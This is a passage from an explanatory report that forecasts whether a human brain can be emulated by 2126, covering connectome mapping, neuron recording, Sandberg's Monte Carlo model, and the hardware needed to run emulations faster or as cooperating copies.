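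People routinely act on chances much smaller than 1%. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Reflective Altruism quotes, note that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a helmet is fanatical. Even thinkers who wanted to ignore small probabilities set the threshold far below 1%. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million.

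Ord and colleagues faced a similar worry, that if tiny risks of disaster count, we could never safely drop a pencil. They answered that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A system with about twice human intelligence is different because people can describe several ways to build one and are working on some of them.

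Thorstad warns about using low probabilities repeatedly. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to a system that meets the quality measure by 2126, then a 1% chance that it would be catastrophic, a 1% chance that a particular project could prevent the catastrophe, and a 1% chance that one more donation would make the difference. The product is one in 100 million, well below Borel's limit, and only an enormous claimed benefit could make the donation look worthwhile. That argument does resemble a mugging, but only because it adds three steps to the 1% forecast.

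## Whether a human brain can be emulated by 2126

To emulate a human brain, researchers would have to map how its neurons connect, find out how living neurons behave, and build a computer model that works the same way. Chalmers allowed centuries for this, while the neuroscientists who answered the 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2125.

Many so-called digital brains would not count as emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that matches only a brain's outputs, and they require a whole-brain model to include at least 90% of the neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people. Such scans blur huge numbers of neurons together, so even a very accurate model would be a simulation.

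A model with enough neurons can still fail to emulate a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but they had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells (Max Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026). Schons led the project behind the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

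### Mapping the wiring

To make a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and their connections, technicians use chemicals to preserve the structure of a dead brain, cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from one slice to the next. People then check its work, because it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two separate ones.

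In September 2026 an international team published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. The map contains 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of work, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron.

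Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, and Schons reports that checking one can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, checking a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million years of labour. In a 2023 report, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the traces would cost $7–21 billion.

Checking is therefore the main task to automate. Google's PATHFINDER software was trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons to recognise realistic neuron shapes, so it can reject unlikely joins. It cuts the human work by a factor of about 80, which would still leave 17,500 years of labour for a mouse brain. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, instead gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which antibodies stain in different colours so that software can tell neighbouring neurons apart.

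Researchers can also avoid electron microscopes by making the brain bigger. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details less than about 200 nanometres apart, and many parts of a neuron are 10 or 20 times smaller than that. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, and it swells to as much as 20 times its original width. At that size, a detail that was 10 nanometres across measures 200. Electron microscopes produce only grey images, but technicians can dye particular proteins in the swollen tissue, which helps them identify the type of neuron.

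Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per traced neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The lower figure applies only to small animals. In rodents, just checking the tracing costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for about $1 billion would require the total cost per neuron to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

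Nobody is close to mapping a whole human brain at the level of individual synapses. The largest piece mapped in that detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when the 2025 report appeared. Images of an entire human brain would take up at least two billion terabytes. But these are problems of cost and scale. Preserved tissue can be stored for years, and a thousand microscopes can image it at once.

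### Recording and modelling living neurons

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to its inputs. In a simple and widely used model, a neuron has a voltage V that drifts back towards a resting level while signals from other neurons push it up or down:

τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + input

The constant τ sets how slowly the voltage drifts back to its resting level. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sends a signal along its connections, and resets. Suppose the threshold is 15 millivolts above the resting level and each incoming signal adds 6 millivolts. Three signals at once make the neuron fire, but the same three spread over a longer time may not, because the voltage leaks away between them.

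Every neuron needs its own values for τ and the threshold, and every connection needs a strength. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and can have millions of adjustable numbers per neuron. Modellers adjust these numbers until the model's output resembles recordings from living neurons.

Most of the difficulty is in the recordings. Thin electrodes can detect every time a neuron fires, but they damage tissue and usually record about a thousand neurons. Researchers can record far more by giving an animal a gene that makes its neurons glow when active, but the glow is usually too slow to show each firing separately. As of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each one fire. MIT's *High-speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across the brain* (2026) announced a new microscope for faster recording in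 zebrafish, whose young are transparent.

Current methods fall far short of recording all the neural activity in a large brain. The best recordings in mice measure about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Measuring all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that physical limits may prevent anyone from recording a whole mammal brain this way.

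Recordings can also be ambiguous. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To find out which, researchers use light to switch single neurons on or off and watch how the others respond.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best recordings (2025) | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten, all complete | About half the neurons | 136 neurons, in a body that wriggles towards a chemical |
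| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished in 2025 | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to see each firing | Circuits for eye control and for following moving surroundings |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Part of the visual cortex |
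| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Full size, with guessed wiring |

Because nobody can record every neuron in a human brain, researchers hope to learn from small animals how a neuron's shape and chemistry predict its behaviour. They could then work out the behaviour of human neurons from scans of dead tissue. One team has recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish while it behaved, then scanned the same fish's brain to map the wiring. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons calls the general approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

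Brain emulation has had some success in flies. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, modeled a fly's brain by simulating each neuron in a simple way and connecting the neurons according to the real wiring. When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that control feeding, in a pattern that roughly matched recordings from live flies. But most of the model brain stayed inactive during the test, and the model couldn't fly, court a mate or learn.

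### How connections change

Learning may be the hardest part to reproduce. A neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, and the equations for this are fairly well established. But the connections between neurons, called synapses, also change. Some strengthen or weaken for a few seconds after heavy use, while others change over minutes or hours and stay that way. Over days and weeks, new synapses form and old ones disappear. Long-term memory depends on these slower changes.

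Neuroscientists know some of the rules for how synapses change. For example, a synapse often gets stronger if the neuron that sends a signal fires just before the one that receives it, and weaker if the order is reversed. But they learned such rules mostly by stimulating neurons artificially, and don't know how well the rules describe a brain under normal conditions. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect what a brain remembers, so the rules must also depend on chemistry.

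These changes are very hard to measure. The methods that show every synapse destroy the brain, so they can image each brain only once. Researchers can keep neurons alive in a dish and examine some of them at different times, but those neurons aren't part of a working brain.

An emulation without rules for changing its connections is "frozen". Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes one that the company Eon Systems presented in March 2026. A model of a fly's 139,255 neurons controls a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms itself, but the emulation cannot form a memory.

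A frozen emulation of a person would resemble someone with severe amnesia. It might handle a short conversation, and if it ran at double speed it could do some brief tasks in half the time. It would fail the other measures of a doubling because it couldn't gain experience over a year-long project, learn a new occupation, or master an unfamiliar subject. It could keep notes, much as a language model works from the text in its context, but it would have to reread them whenever it lost track of what it was doing.

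Small errors in the rules could also build up. If a faulty rule strengthened a synapse by an extra 0.1% every hour, the synapse would be about twice as strong as it should be after a month (1.001^720 ≈ 2). Real brains have ways of keeping their activity stable, and an emulation would need to copy those too.

On the other hand, the rules may not have to be perfect. People who take antidepressants or sleep badly learn somewhat differently, but they still learn. Neurons of the same type probably follow similar rules, so researchers may have to discover them only once per type.

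### Forty years of the worm

Sceptics often argue that emulating the human brain's 86 billion neurons looks hopeless because nobody has faithfully emulated the 300 neurons of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to emulate it since 2011. One of the best models, from 2024, includes 136 of the neurons and moves a simulated body in a realistic zigzag, but it can't do most of what a worm does.

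Schons replies that a small brain isn't necessarily easy to study. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current software can follow. The best recordings capture about half the neurons in worms held still, and less than a third in worms that move freely. Researchers couldn't switch on single neurons in worms with light until 2005. So modellers have had the wiring for forty years but still lack the data to set the numbers in their equations.

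Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Forty years of failure by so few people is weaker evidence that a brain can't be emulated than the same failure by a large industry would be.

But better recordings won't necessarily solve the problem. When one team stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured responses across 23,433 pairs, signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because some chemicals spread between neurons outside the synapses. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds, but predicting two minutes would take data from an estimated 8,400 worms.

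Schons's reply explains why progress on emulating the worm has been so slow, but it is less reassuring about emulating people. Recording a human brain doesn't involve tracking a moving head under a microscope, as it does with the worm, but a complete recording is much further off. If a lack of recordings stopped the worm models, a human emulation will depend on predicting how neurons behave from their structure, and nobody has yet shown that this works for a whole animal.

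### Missing technology and missing chemistry

*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) lists four technologies that an emulation requires: scanning the brain, turning the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings for it. Yudkowsky's warning about multiplying the probabilities of separate steps applies here, because progress on one technology would encourage people to invest in the others, and simulating the body is probably much easier than the rest.

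Eth and his co-authors were less sceptical than such a list might suggest. They thought the most likely scenario for 2063 was one in which emulation succeeds. Their biggest technical uncertainty was whether anyone would develop tiny probes to record neurons inside a living brain. The 2025 report also treats recording as a major obstacle, which suggests they were right to focus on it.

Emulation may also face obstacles that nobody has listed. Alstott's *Will We Hit a Wall?* (2014) points out that most forecasts consider only some of the technologies that emulation depends on, and that slow progress in any of the others could delay the whole project. This is a reason to lower an estimate a little, though a century leaves time to get around many obstacles.

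In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) argues that even a perfect connectome would leave out too much. Serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals change how neurons behave without changing which ones connect, as when a drug makes someone calm or excited. In the worm, such chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. Mandelbaum thinks emulation would be out of reach even in the medium to long term if it had to copy a brain molecule by molecule.

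This is a strong argument against relying on wiring alone, but the people trying to build emulations don't plan to rely on it alone. Schons's list of essential parts includes hormones, some cells other than neurons, and connections that change with activity. No existing model has all of these. There are also many levels of detail between a wiring diagram and a copy of every molecule, and nobody knows how much of this detail matters. Schons accepts that researchers might need to label hundreds of kinds of molecules instead of a few, which would make scanning slower and more expensive.

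Mandelbaum also doubts that an emulation would want to do anything. According to one theory of consciousness, only the right kind of biological tissue can have experiences. If so, an emulation would feel nothing, and Mandelbaum suspects that it would then have no desires and no reason to work. But an accurate emulation would reproduce the physical causes of a person's behaviour. If the person would start writing when asked, the emulation would move its simulated hand in the same way, even if it felt nothing. The objection about chemistry therefore matters more here.

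### Schons's dates

Schons gives what he calls "optimistic" estimates for three stages:

| Stage | Date | Cost | Allowance for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young zebrafish | Within 3 to 8 years | About $100 million | None stated |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 more years, 10 times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years, 10 times the cost |

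Fifty years after the late 2040s is the late 2090s, more than 25 years before 2126, so the century is long enough if Schons is even roughly right.

But the mouse and human dates apply only if a brain with fewer than a million neurons is emulated first. Schons doesn't say how likely that is, or how confident he is that the true dates fall within his allowances. His cost estimates are also hard to reconcile. He expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars, and says that simply extrapolating to a human connectome gives about $100 billion at today's equipment prices. That is more than his estimate for the entire human emulation, so either equipment must become cheaper or the project will need some of the tenfold allowance.

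AI might speed up the work, as it has already sped up tracing. Schons doubts that it will transform the whole process, because tissue takes time to prepare and scan, and each stage has to wait for the one before it.

He expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. It wouldn't have a particular person's memories or personality, but a twice-human system doesn't need them. A generic brain is also easier to emulate, since no single brain has to supply all the data.

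### What would justify 20% or 80%

We can divide this step into two parts. The first is the chance that someone emulates a small animal, including its ability to learn, early enough to leave time for a human brain. The second is the chance that someone then emulates a human brain by 2126. Multiplying estimates of 95% and 85% gives 81% overall, while estimates of 50% and 40% give 20%.

The main reason for a figure near 80% is that Schons's forecast could be 75 years too early and a human brain would still be emulated by 2126. Mapping costs for small animals have fallen 165-fold since the 1980s, and nobody knows of a physical barrier to mapping a human brain. The field is so small that a few billion dollars could change its pace. A forecaster near 80% would also expect the rules for learning to be fairly similar across animals, so that work on flies and fish helps with emulating human brains.

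A forecaster who puts the probability near 20% would instead expect human neurons to depend on chemical details that studies of small animals don't reveal and scans of dead tissue don't show. Without complete recordings, researchers might have a human-sized model that behaves wrongly and no way to find out why. Few people will want to spend tens of billions of dollars on an emulation if other kinds of AI can already do most of what it could do. An interruption could also stop the work.

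A 50% chance of emulating a small animal's brain within a century looks too low. Flies and young zebrafish are cheap to study, and researchers can already map their brains and switch their neurons on and off. Serious doubt is easier to defend for the human brain. Multiplying 90% for the small animal by 50% for the human brain gives 45% overall, close to the even odds that the neuroscientists' median date implies.

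If someone built an emulated fly or fish that learned like a real one, that would settle the first part and raise even the sceptic's figure from 20% to 40%. A figure of 80% will be very hard to defend if nobody has built one by the 2050s, despite good recordings and much more money.

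## How the forecast date of emulation moves with its assumptions

The estimates of 20%, 45% and 80% for emulating a human brain by 2126 each come from multiplying two guesses. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, built a more detailed model in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). He gave each uncertain input a range of values and had a computer calculate when emulation would arrive. He then changed some of the assumptions and ran the model again, which makes the paper a good worked example of a sensitivity analysis.

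In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a given range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The share of runs with a particular result is an estimate of its probability, though the estimate is only as good as the ranges. For example, to estimate the chance that two dice add up to more than nine, someone could roll them 100,000 times and count how often they do, which would be about one roll in six.

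### How the model works

Each run of Sandberg's model starts with five random draws:

- **Detail:** how finely the emulation must copy the brain. Modelling neurons as simple units that fire takes roughly 10^18 operations a second. Tracking the electrical state of every small part of each neuron takes about 10^22, and adding the cell's proteins takes about 10^26. Nobody knows which is necessary, so the draws centre on the electrical level, which experts at a workshop had favoured.
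- **Budget:** between $1 million and $1 billion for the computer. A budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
- **Computing power per dollar:** an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Sandberg fitted a new curve in each run to a random sample of historical data, so the ceiling varies enormously.
- **Scanning:** serious research begins at a random date within 30 years, and then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
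- **Neuroscience:** the time researchers need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. It starts on the same date as scanning but has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg thought this was the hardest part to estimate.

Emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Hardware is ready in the first year that the budget buys enough computing power. If hardware is ready in 2048, scanning in 2041 and neuroscience in 2063, emulation arrives in 2063, and it would still arrive then if scanning took ten years longer. In some runs, the computing curve levels off too low for emulation ever to arrive.

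### What 2064 means

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In 20% of them, the hardware never became good enough. Among the rest, a quarter reached emulation by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% did so before 2040. Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The median of 2064 is therefore conditional on emulation arriving at all. People often omit this condition. For instance, AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* says only that Sandberg "predicts a median of 2064". The model implies a 40% chance of emulation by 2064 (0.8 × 0.5), not the 50% a reader would naturally infer. The chance reaches 50% around 2071, when 62.5% of the successful runs have produced emulation.

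Which technology comes last also affects how much warning people would get. If it is hardware, researchers will be able to emulate small animals years before they can afford to emulate a human brain. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of little apparent progress.

The technology that arrives last also affects the amount of spare hardware. When hardware comes last, the project can only just afford one emulation, so $1 million buys somewhere between a thousandth of an emulation and a whole one. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers have had time to improve further. In the densest part of the results, $1 million then runs fewer than 1,000 emulations, but in the extreme cases it runs billions. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases. Some of the spare hardware could instead run a single emulation faster, to the extent that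 its work can be divided among processors.

### Two other computing curves

The first versions of Sandberg's model used older data on computing costs, which the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. With that data, 51% of runs never succeed, but the median date among those that do moves five years earlier, to 2059.

Most of this apparent contradiction arises because the median counts only runs that reach emulation, and the late ones drop out. Suppose that five runs reach emulation in 2050, 2060, 2070, 2090 and 2110, so the median is 2070. If lower computing ceilings turn the last two into "never", the median of the remaining three is 2060, although no run reaches emulation sooner. Using Nordhaus's data has a similar effect because the fitted curves level off much lower. In 2100 a dollar typically buys less than a ten-billionth of the computing power it buys in the main version. Runs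 in which emulation needs a lot of computing would have succeeded late, but now they never succeed. Among the runs that still succeed, hardware is the last technology to arrive in only 32%.

The older data also produces a small real speed-up. About 5% of all runs with it succeed before 2040, compared with 2% in the main version. By the mid-2050s, however, the share of runs that have succeeded is lower with the older data than in the main version, and it stays lower.

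Sandberg also ran a version that replaced the S-curve with a pure exponential. An exponential has no ceiling, so hardware can no longer cause permanent failure, but the median date moves later, to 2115, with quartiles of 2101 and 2129. A single exponential has to fit the whole history of computing, including long periods of slower growth, so it misses the faster growth after 2000 and takes longer to reach the required level.

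None of these medians tells us the chance of emulation by 2126. A rough calculation for each version goes as follows:

1. In the main version, 80% of runs succeed eventually. Sandberg mentions a tail of about 10% for success after this century, which leaves around 70% by 2100. The figure for 2126 must lie between 70% and 80%, so 75% is a reasonable estimate.
2. That means about 94% of the successful runs have finished by 2126 (75 ÷ 80). If the same is true with the older data, where 49% succeed eventually, the chance is 46%. It can't be above 49%, and it can't be below 37%, because three quarters of the successes come by 2074.
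3. With the exponential, every run gets enough hardware in the end. The deadline falls 11 years after the median and three years before the upper quartile. Fitting a bell curve to the quartiles gives about 70%.

| Computing assumption | Never arrives | Median, if it arrives | Chance by 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, newer data | 20% | 2064 | about 75% |
| S-curve, older data | 51% | 2059 | about 46% |
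| Exponential | 0% | 2115 | about 70% |

The version with the earliest median has the lowest chance of success by 2126. The exponential version's median is 51 years later than the main version's, but its chance of success by 2126 is almost as high. By 2100, the exponential version gives a chance of just under 25%, compared with about 70% for the main version.

Delay also affects the two versions very differently. If every successful run took 30 years longer, the chance of success by 2126 would fall from 75% to a little under 70% in the main version, because most successes come decades before then, and from 70% to about 18% in the exponential version.

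### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson discussed the version with the 2059 median on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He praised the attempt but thought its limit on computing was "crazy implausible". In that version, the cost of computing levels off for good by about 2040. If an emulation is still too expensive by then, growing a brain in a womb will remain cheaper than running one in a machine for ages. Hanson accepted that progress could slow down, but he saw no reason for it to stop so soon, especially when biological brains look far from optimal. He also objected that a fixed limit on the budget implies that the economy stops growing.

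A reader on Overcoming Bias defended the floor by pointing out that the comparison is between using proteins and *emulating* proteins. Calculating what a messy physical system does can take far more resources than letting it happen. So brain emulation could stay expensive forever while machines that do similar work by other methods become cheap. This reply is good if an emulation has to track proteins, but much weaker if simple models of neurons are enough.

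The revised paper partly answers Hanson's criticism. With newer data, the share of runs that never succeed falls from 51% to 20%, and the exponential version has no minimum price. Sandberg concedes in the paper that physical limits need not set one, since a rich enough civilisation could afford vast resources. But the main version keeps the S-curve, and no version allows a budget above $1 billion.

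No other curve is obviously better. Sandberg objects to joining several exponentials together, although the history of computing seems to fit that pattern, because the modeller can place the next bend near or after the end of the data. A bend there can produce almost any forecast without fitting the past any worse.

### The assumptions twelve years later

Computing costs are still falling. *Trends in GPU price performance*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found that graphics chips' performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* found that the doubling time for AI chips has been 1.7 years since 2023. These findings don't refute the S-curve, which also looks like steady growth until it starts to level off.

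The 2115 median looks too late, at least for hardware. Schons estimates that a human-sized model made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 graphics chips, or 10^19 operations a second. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 for a leading chip, those would cost $520 million, already within Sandberg's range of budgets. Tracking the electrical state of each part of a neuron would take about 1,000 times more computing. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, $520 million would buy that much computing in about 17 years, in the early 2040s.

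This calculation counts only raw processing, as Sandberg's model does. He assumed that memory would be sufficient many years before processing was. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware limits for emulating mammal-sized brains are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips. The Fudan University model of 86 billion neurons ran 120 times slower than real time, mainly because its chips had to wait for messages from one another.

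Hanson's point about budgets has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, 60 times Sandberg's limit for a whole project. Raising that limit to $100 billion would have the same effect as about 11 or 12 years of progress at the current rate, but nobody is offering to spend that much on emulation. Electricity could also be a problem. In some of Sandberg's runs, the first emulation uses more power than the whole world generated in 2010, and the model leaves out the cost of that power.

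Scanning now looks harder than the model assumed. Sandberg set no limit on its cost and assumed it would take about as long as the Human Genome Project did. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that scanning a human brain would cost around $100 billion with today's electron microscopes, or perhaps $4 billion with an improved version of expansion microscopy that nobody has yet put together.

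The start date has slipped too. Sandberg's model starts when small exploratory scans give way to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains, which he assumed could happen at any time from 2014 to 2044. In forty percent of his runs this shift had happened by 2026, but for human brains it arguably has not. Discarding those runs moves the average start from 2029 to 2035, which makes little difference to a forecast for 2126.

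Neuroscience is a bigger worry than hardware. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says the main barrier to better models is experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms", whereas hardware was the last requirement to be met in most of Sandberg's successful runs. His model has no separate input for recording living neurons, and it omits the rules by which connections change. The 2026 memo shows how uncertain that last part is. A million laboratory measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed.

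### What the model takes for granted

Every run assumes that researchers can work out how to interpret a scan if they work on it long enough. Sandberg says this is optimistic, and that no emulation will arrive if, for example, brains are not computable or scans can't capture the relevant details. He left this possibility out because he saw no way to estimate its probability. The 20% in the main version is therefore only the chance that hardware never becomes good enough. Someone who sees a further 20% chance that emulation is impossible for one of these other reasons would lower the figure for 2126 from 75% to 60% (0.75 × 0.8).

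The model also leaves out wars, bans and loss of interest. Sandberg describes most of its inputs as his own guesses, and running the model 100,000 times makes the arithmetic precise without making those guesses more accurate.

Other forecasts suggest how much the date depends on whose guesses are used. The forecasting site Metaculus asks *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), and in October 2025 the estimate of the 173 people who had answered was November 2073. The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed gave roughly even odds by 2126, which are not conditional on success because they could answer "Never". They were even more cautious about earlier dates, with a median estimate of a 10% chance by 2075, while Sandberg's main version gives about 54%.

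## From a working emulation to a system twice as capable

A working emulation of a human brain would be about as capable as one person. To double that, its makers could run it faster, run several copies that work together, copy an unusually able person, or edit the emulated brain. These methods help with different measures of "twice human":

| Method | Measure | Probability of a doubling by 2126, given a working emulation |
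|---|---|---|
| Run it faster | Speed | 70% to 95% |
| Run cooperating copies | Output | 40% to 90% |
| Run cooperating copies | Task length | 40% to 80% |
| Copy the ablest people | Quality | Almost 0%, by definition |
| Edit the brain | Quality | 10% to 50% |

Like Nielsen's ranges, these are judgements about what a careful person could defend, not results from a survey or experiment. They assume that the emulation can learn and arrives by about 2100, which leaves at least 25 years to improve it.

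### The hardware for one emulation

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Fudan University model of 86 billion simplified neurons, which ran on 14,012 graphics chips. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. The model is usually described as running at 1/120 of real time, which is its slowest result. Running at twice human speed would require a 130-fold speedup from the fastest result and a nearly 240-fold speedup from the slowest.

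According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the same project, the main bottleneck was the size of the memory and the speed at which data moves in and out of it and between chips, rather than arithmetic. The model also had fewer than 600 connections per neuron, whereas a real neuron has thousands, and the connections never changed.

The 2026 memo that priced a human brain scan also estimated what a more realistic emulation would need to run at human speed. A simple program would update all 170 trillion connections 10,000 times a second, which would take at least 400,000 H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. But most neurons fire only a few times a second, so nearly all of those updates would be unnecessary. If the program updates a connection only when a signal arrives, the main limit becomes the memory needed to store the connections, roughly 1 million to 3.5 million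 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one emulation would need about 10,000 to 40,000 of them.

On these figures, doubling the speed might take no extra chips. The program simulates the brain in steps of 100 microseconds. At human speed the computer has 100 microseconds to finish each step, and at double speed it has 50. With 20,000 chips, the arithmetic for the neurons takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves 39 for everything else. At five times human speed only 9 would be left, and at ten times the arithmetic alone would take longer than the 10 microseconds available.

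### Why more chips may not help

Nobody has shown that the data for a whole human brain can move that fast. If it can't, adding chips may not solve the problem. Suppose each step takes 100 microseconds, with arithmetic taking 60 and messages between chips taking 40. Doubling the number of chips cuts the arithmetic to 30, but the messages still take 40, so the emulation runs only 1.4 times as fast. Even with unlimited chips, it could run at most 2.5 times as fast. If messages took more than 50 of the 100 microseconds, no number of chips would double the speed.

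*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reached this limit on a Chinese supercomputer, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on up to 18,432 linked computers. Using four times as many computers made the whole-brain model almost 3.8 times as fast, which is close to ideal. But doubling the number of computers from 9,216 to 18,432 made a half-brain model only about 1.5 times as fast, because each computer no longer had enough arithmetic to do while it waited for messages. A whole-brain model would probably reach the same limit on a machine twice as large, because each computer would then handle equally few neurons.

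Feng and colleagues also developed a memory-saving method that an emulation couldn't use. Instead of storing a neuron's connections, the program can recreate them from a random-number formula each time the neuron fires. In a test, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use by nearly 80%. The method works only because the model's detailed wiring is random and never changes, whereas an emulation has to store wiring from real brains, which changes as the emulation learns.

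A better way to gain speed is to build hardware that suits the problem. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares attempts to speed up a model of the roughly 100,000 neurons under one square millimetre of cortex. In 2018 the fastest version ran at about half real-time speed. By 2023 a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips ran it 20 times faster than real time, about 37 times the 2018 speed. An analogue system that gives each neuron its own circuit has run a reduced version of the model 10,000 times faster than real time.

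These results don't carry over directly to a whole brain. Senk and colleagues report that a model of 32 areas of a monkey's visual system is still far from real time, and that adding slow processes such as learning increases the computation any model needs. Delays between computers also limit speed. At 100 times human speed, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, and a single message over a modern network takes about half a microsecond. An emulation may not be able to think two million times as fast as a brain, even though electronic signals travel about that much faster than nerve signals.

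A doubling is a much smaller target, and the small cortical model passed it years ago. Someone who gives it only a 70% chance might expect the first emulation to run far below human speed, perhaps because it has to track proteins as well as electrical signals. Someone who gives it 95% would point out that engineers would have decades to design special hardware for an emulation that already worked.

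If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, as in about a third of the successful runs in Sandberg's main version, computers will have had extra years to improve, and hardware may be abundant by the time emulation works. That would make it easy to store the connections and pay for many copies, but it would not make messages travel faster. A project with 1,000 times the chips it needs could therefore run 1,000 emulations at human speed much more easily than one at 1,000 times human speed.

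### Copies and the people to copy

The output measure requires the work of two experts at the price of one. Two copies of an emulation do twice the work of one but also cost twice as much, so copying satisfies the measure only if each copy is cheap. At $2 an hour per chip, an emulation on 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour. A human expert might cost $200 an hour, so each copy could cost at most $100 an hour, which is a 400-fold reduction. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 to 2.5 years, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, that reduction would take 15 to 22 years.

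The necessary reduction in hardware costs could take longer, because most of the requirement is for memory, which may not get cheaper as quickly as processing. If the emulations ran at five times human speed on the same chips, costs would need to fall only 80-fold. Thorstad, who is sceptical about rapid progress in general, accepts that the makers of a first emulation might quickly find ways to simplify it so that it runs faster. They could also copy people from different occupations, which the output measure requires. A probability near 40% makes sense for someone who expects computing to stop getting cheaper soon, and one near 90% for someone who expects both cheaper hardware and simpler emulations.

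Copies can help with long tasks by making several attempts. The expert in the earlier example succeeds at half of six-month projects but only a quarter of year-long ones. If three copies of that expert attempt a year-long project independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. The copies would then succeed at least half the time on projects twice as long, provided that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. But the copies start with the same memories and habits, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always fail together, the chance stays at 25%.

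Human teams offer some evidence that cooperation helps. Kaj Sotala's survey of research on expertise, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reports that in the first year of the tournament that identified the superforecasters, teams beat individuals with similar training by 0.05 to 0.10 points. The superforecasters beat everyone else by 0.12 points. The members of those teams knew different things, so copies of one person would probably gain less from working together, at least until they had learned different subjects.

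Choosing whom to copy could greatly affect output, since a brilliant person's emulation costs no more to run than anyone else's. Sotala cites a long-running study of gifted young people, in which 19% of those ranked in the top one in 10,000 later earned patents, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom quarter of the top 1%. The figure for the general population is about 1%. But selection alone can't satisfy the quality measure, because that measure requires a lead over the best humans and a perfect copy of the best human would only equal that person.

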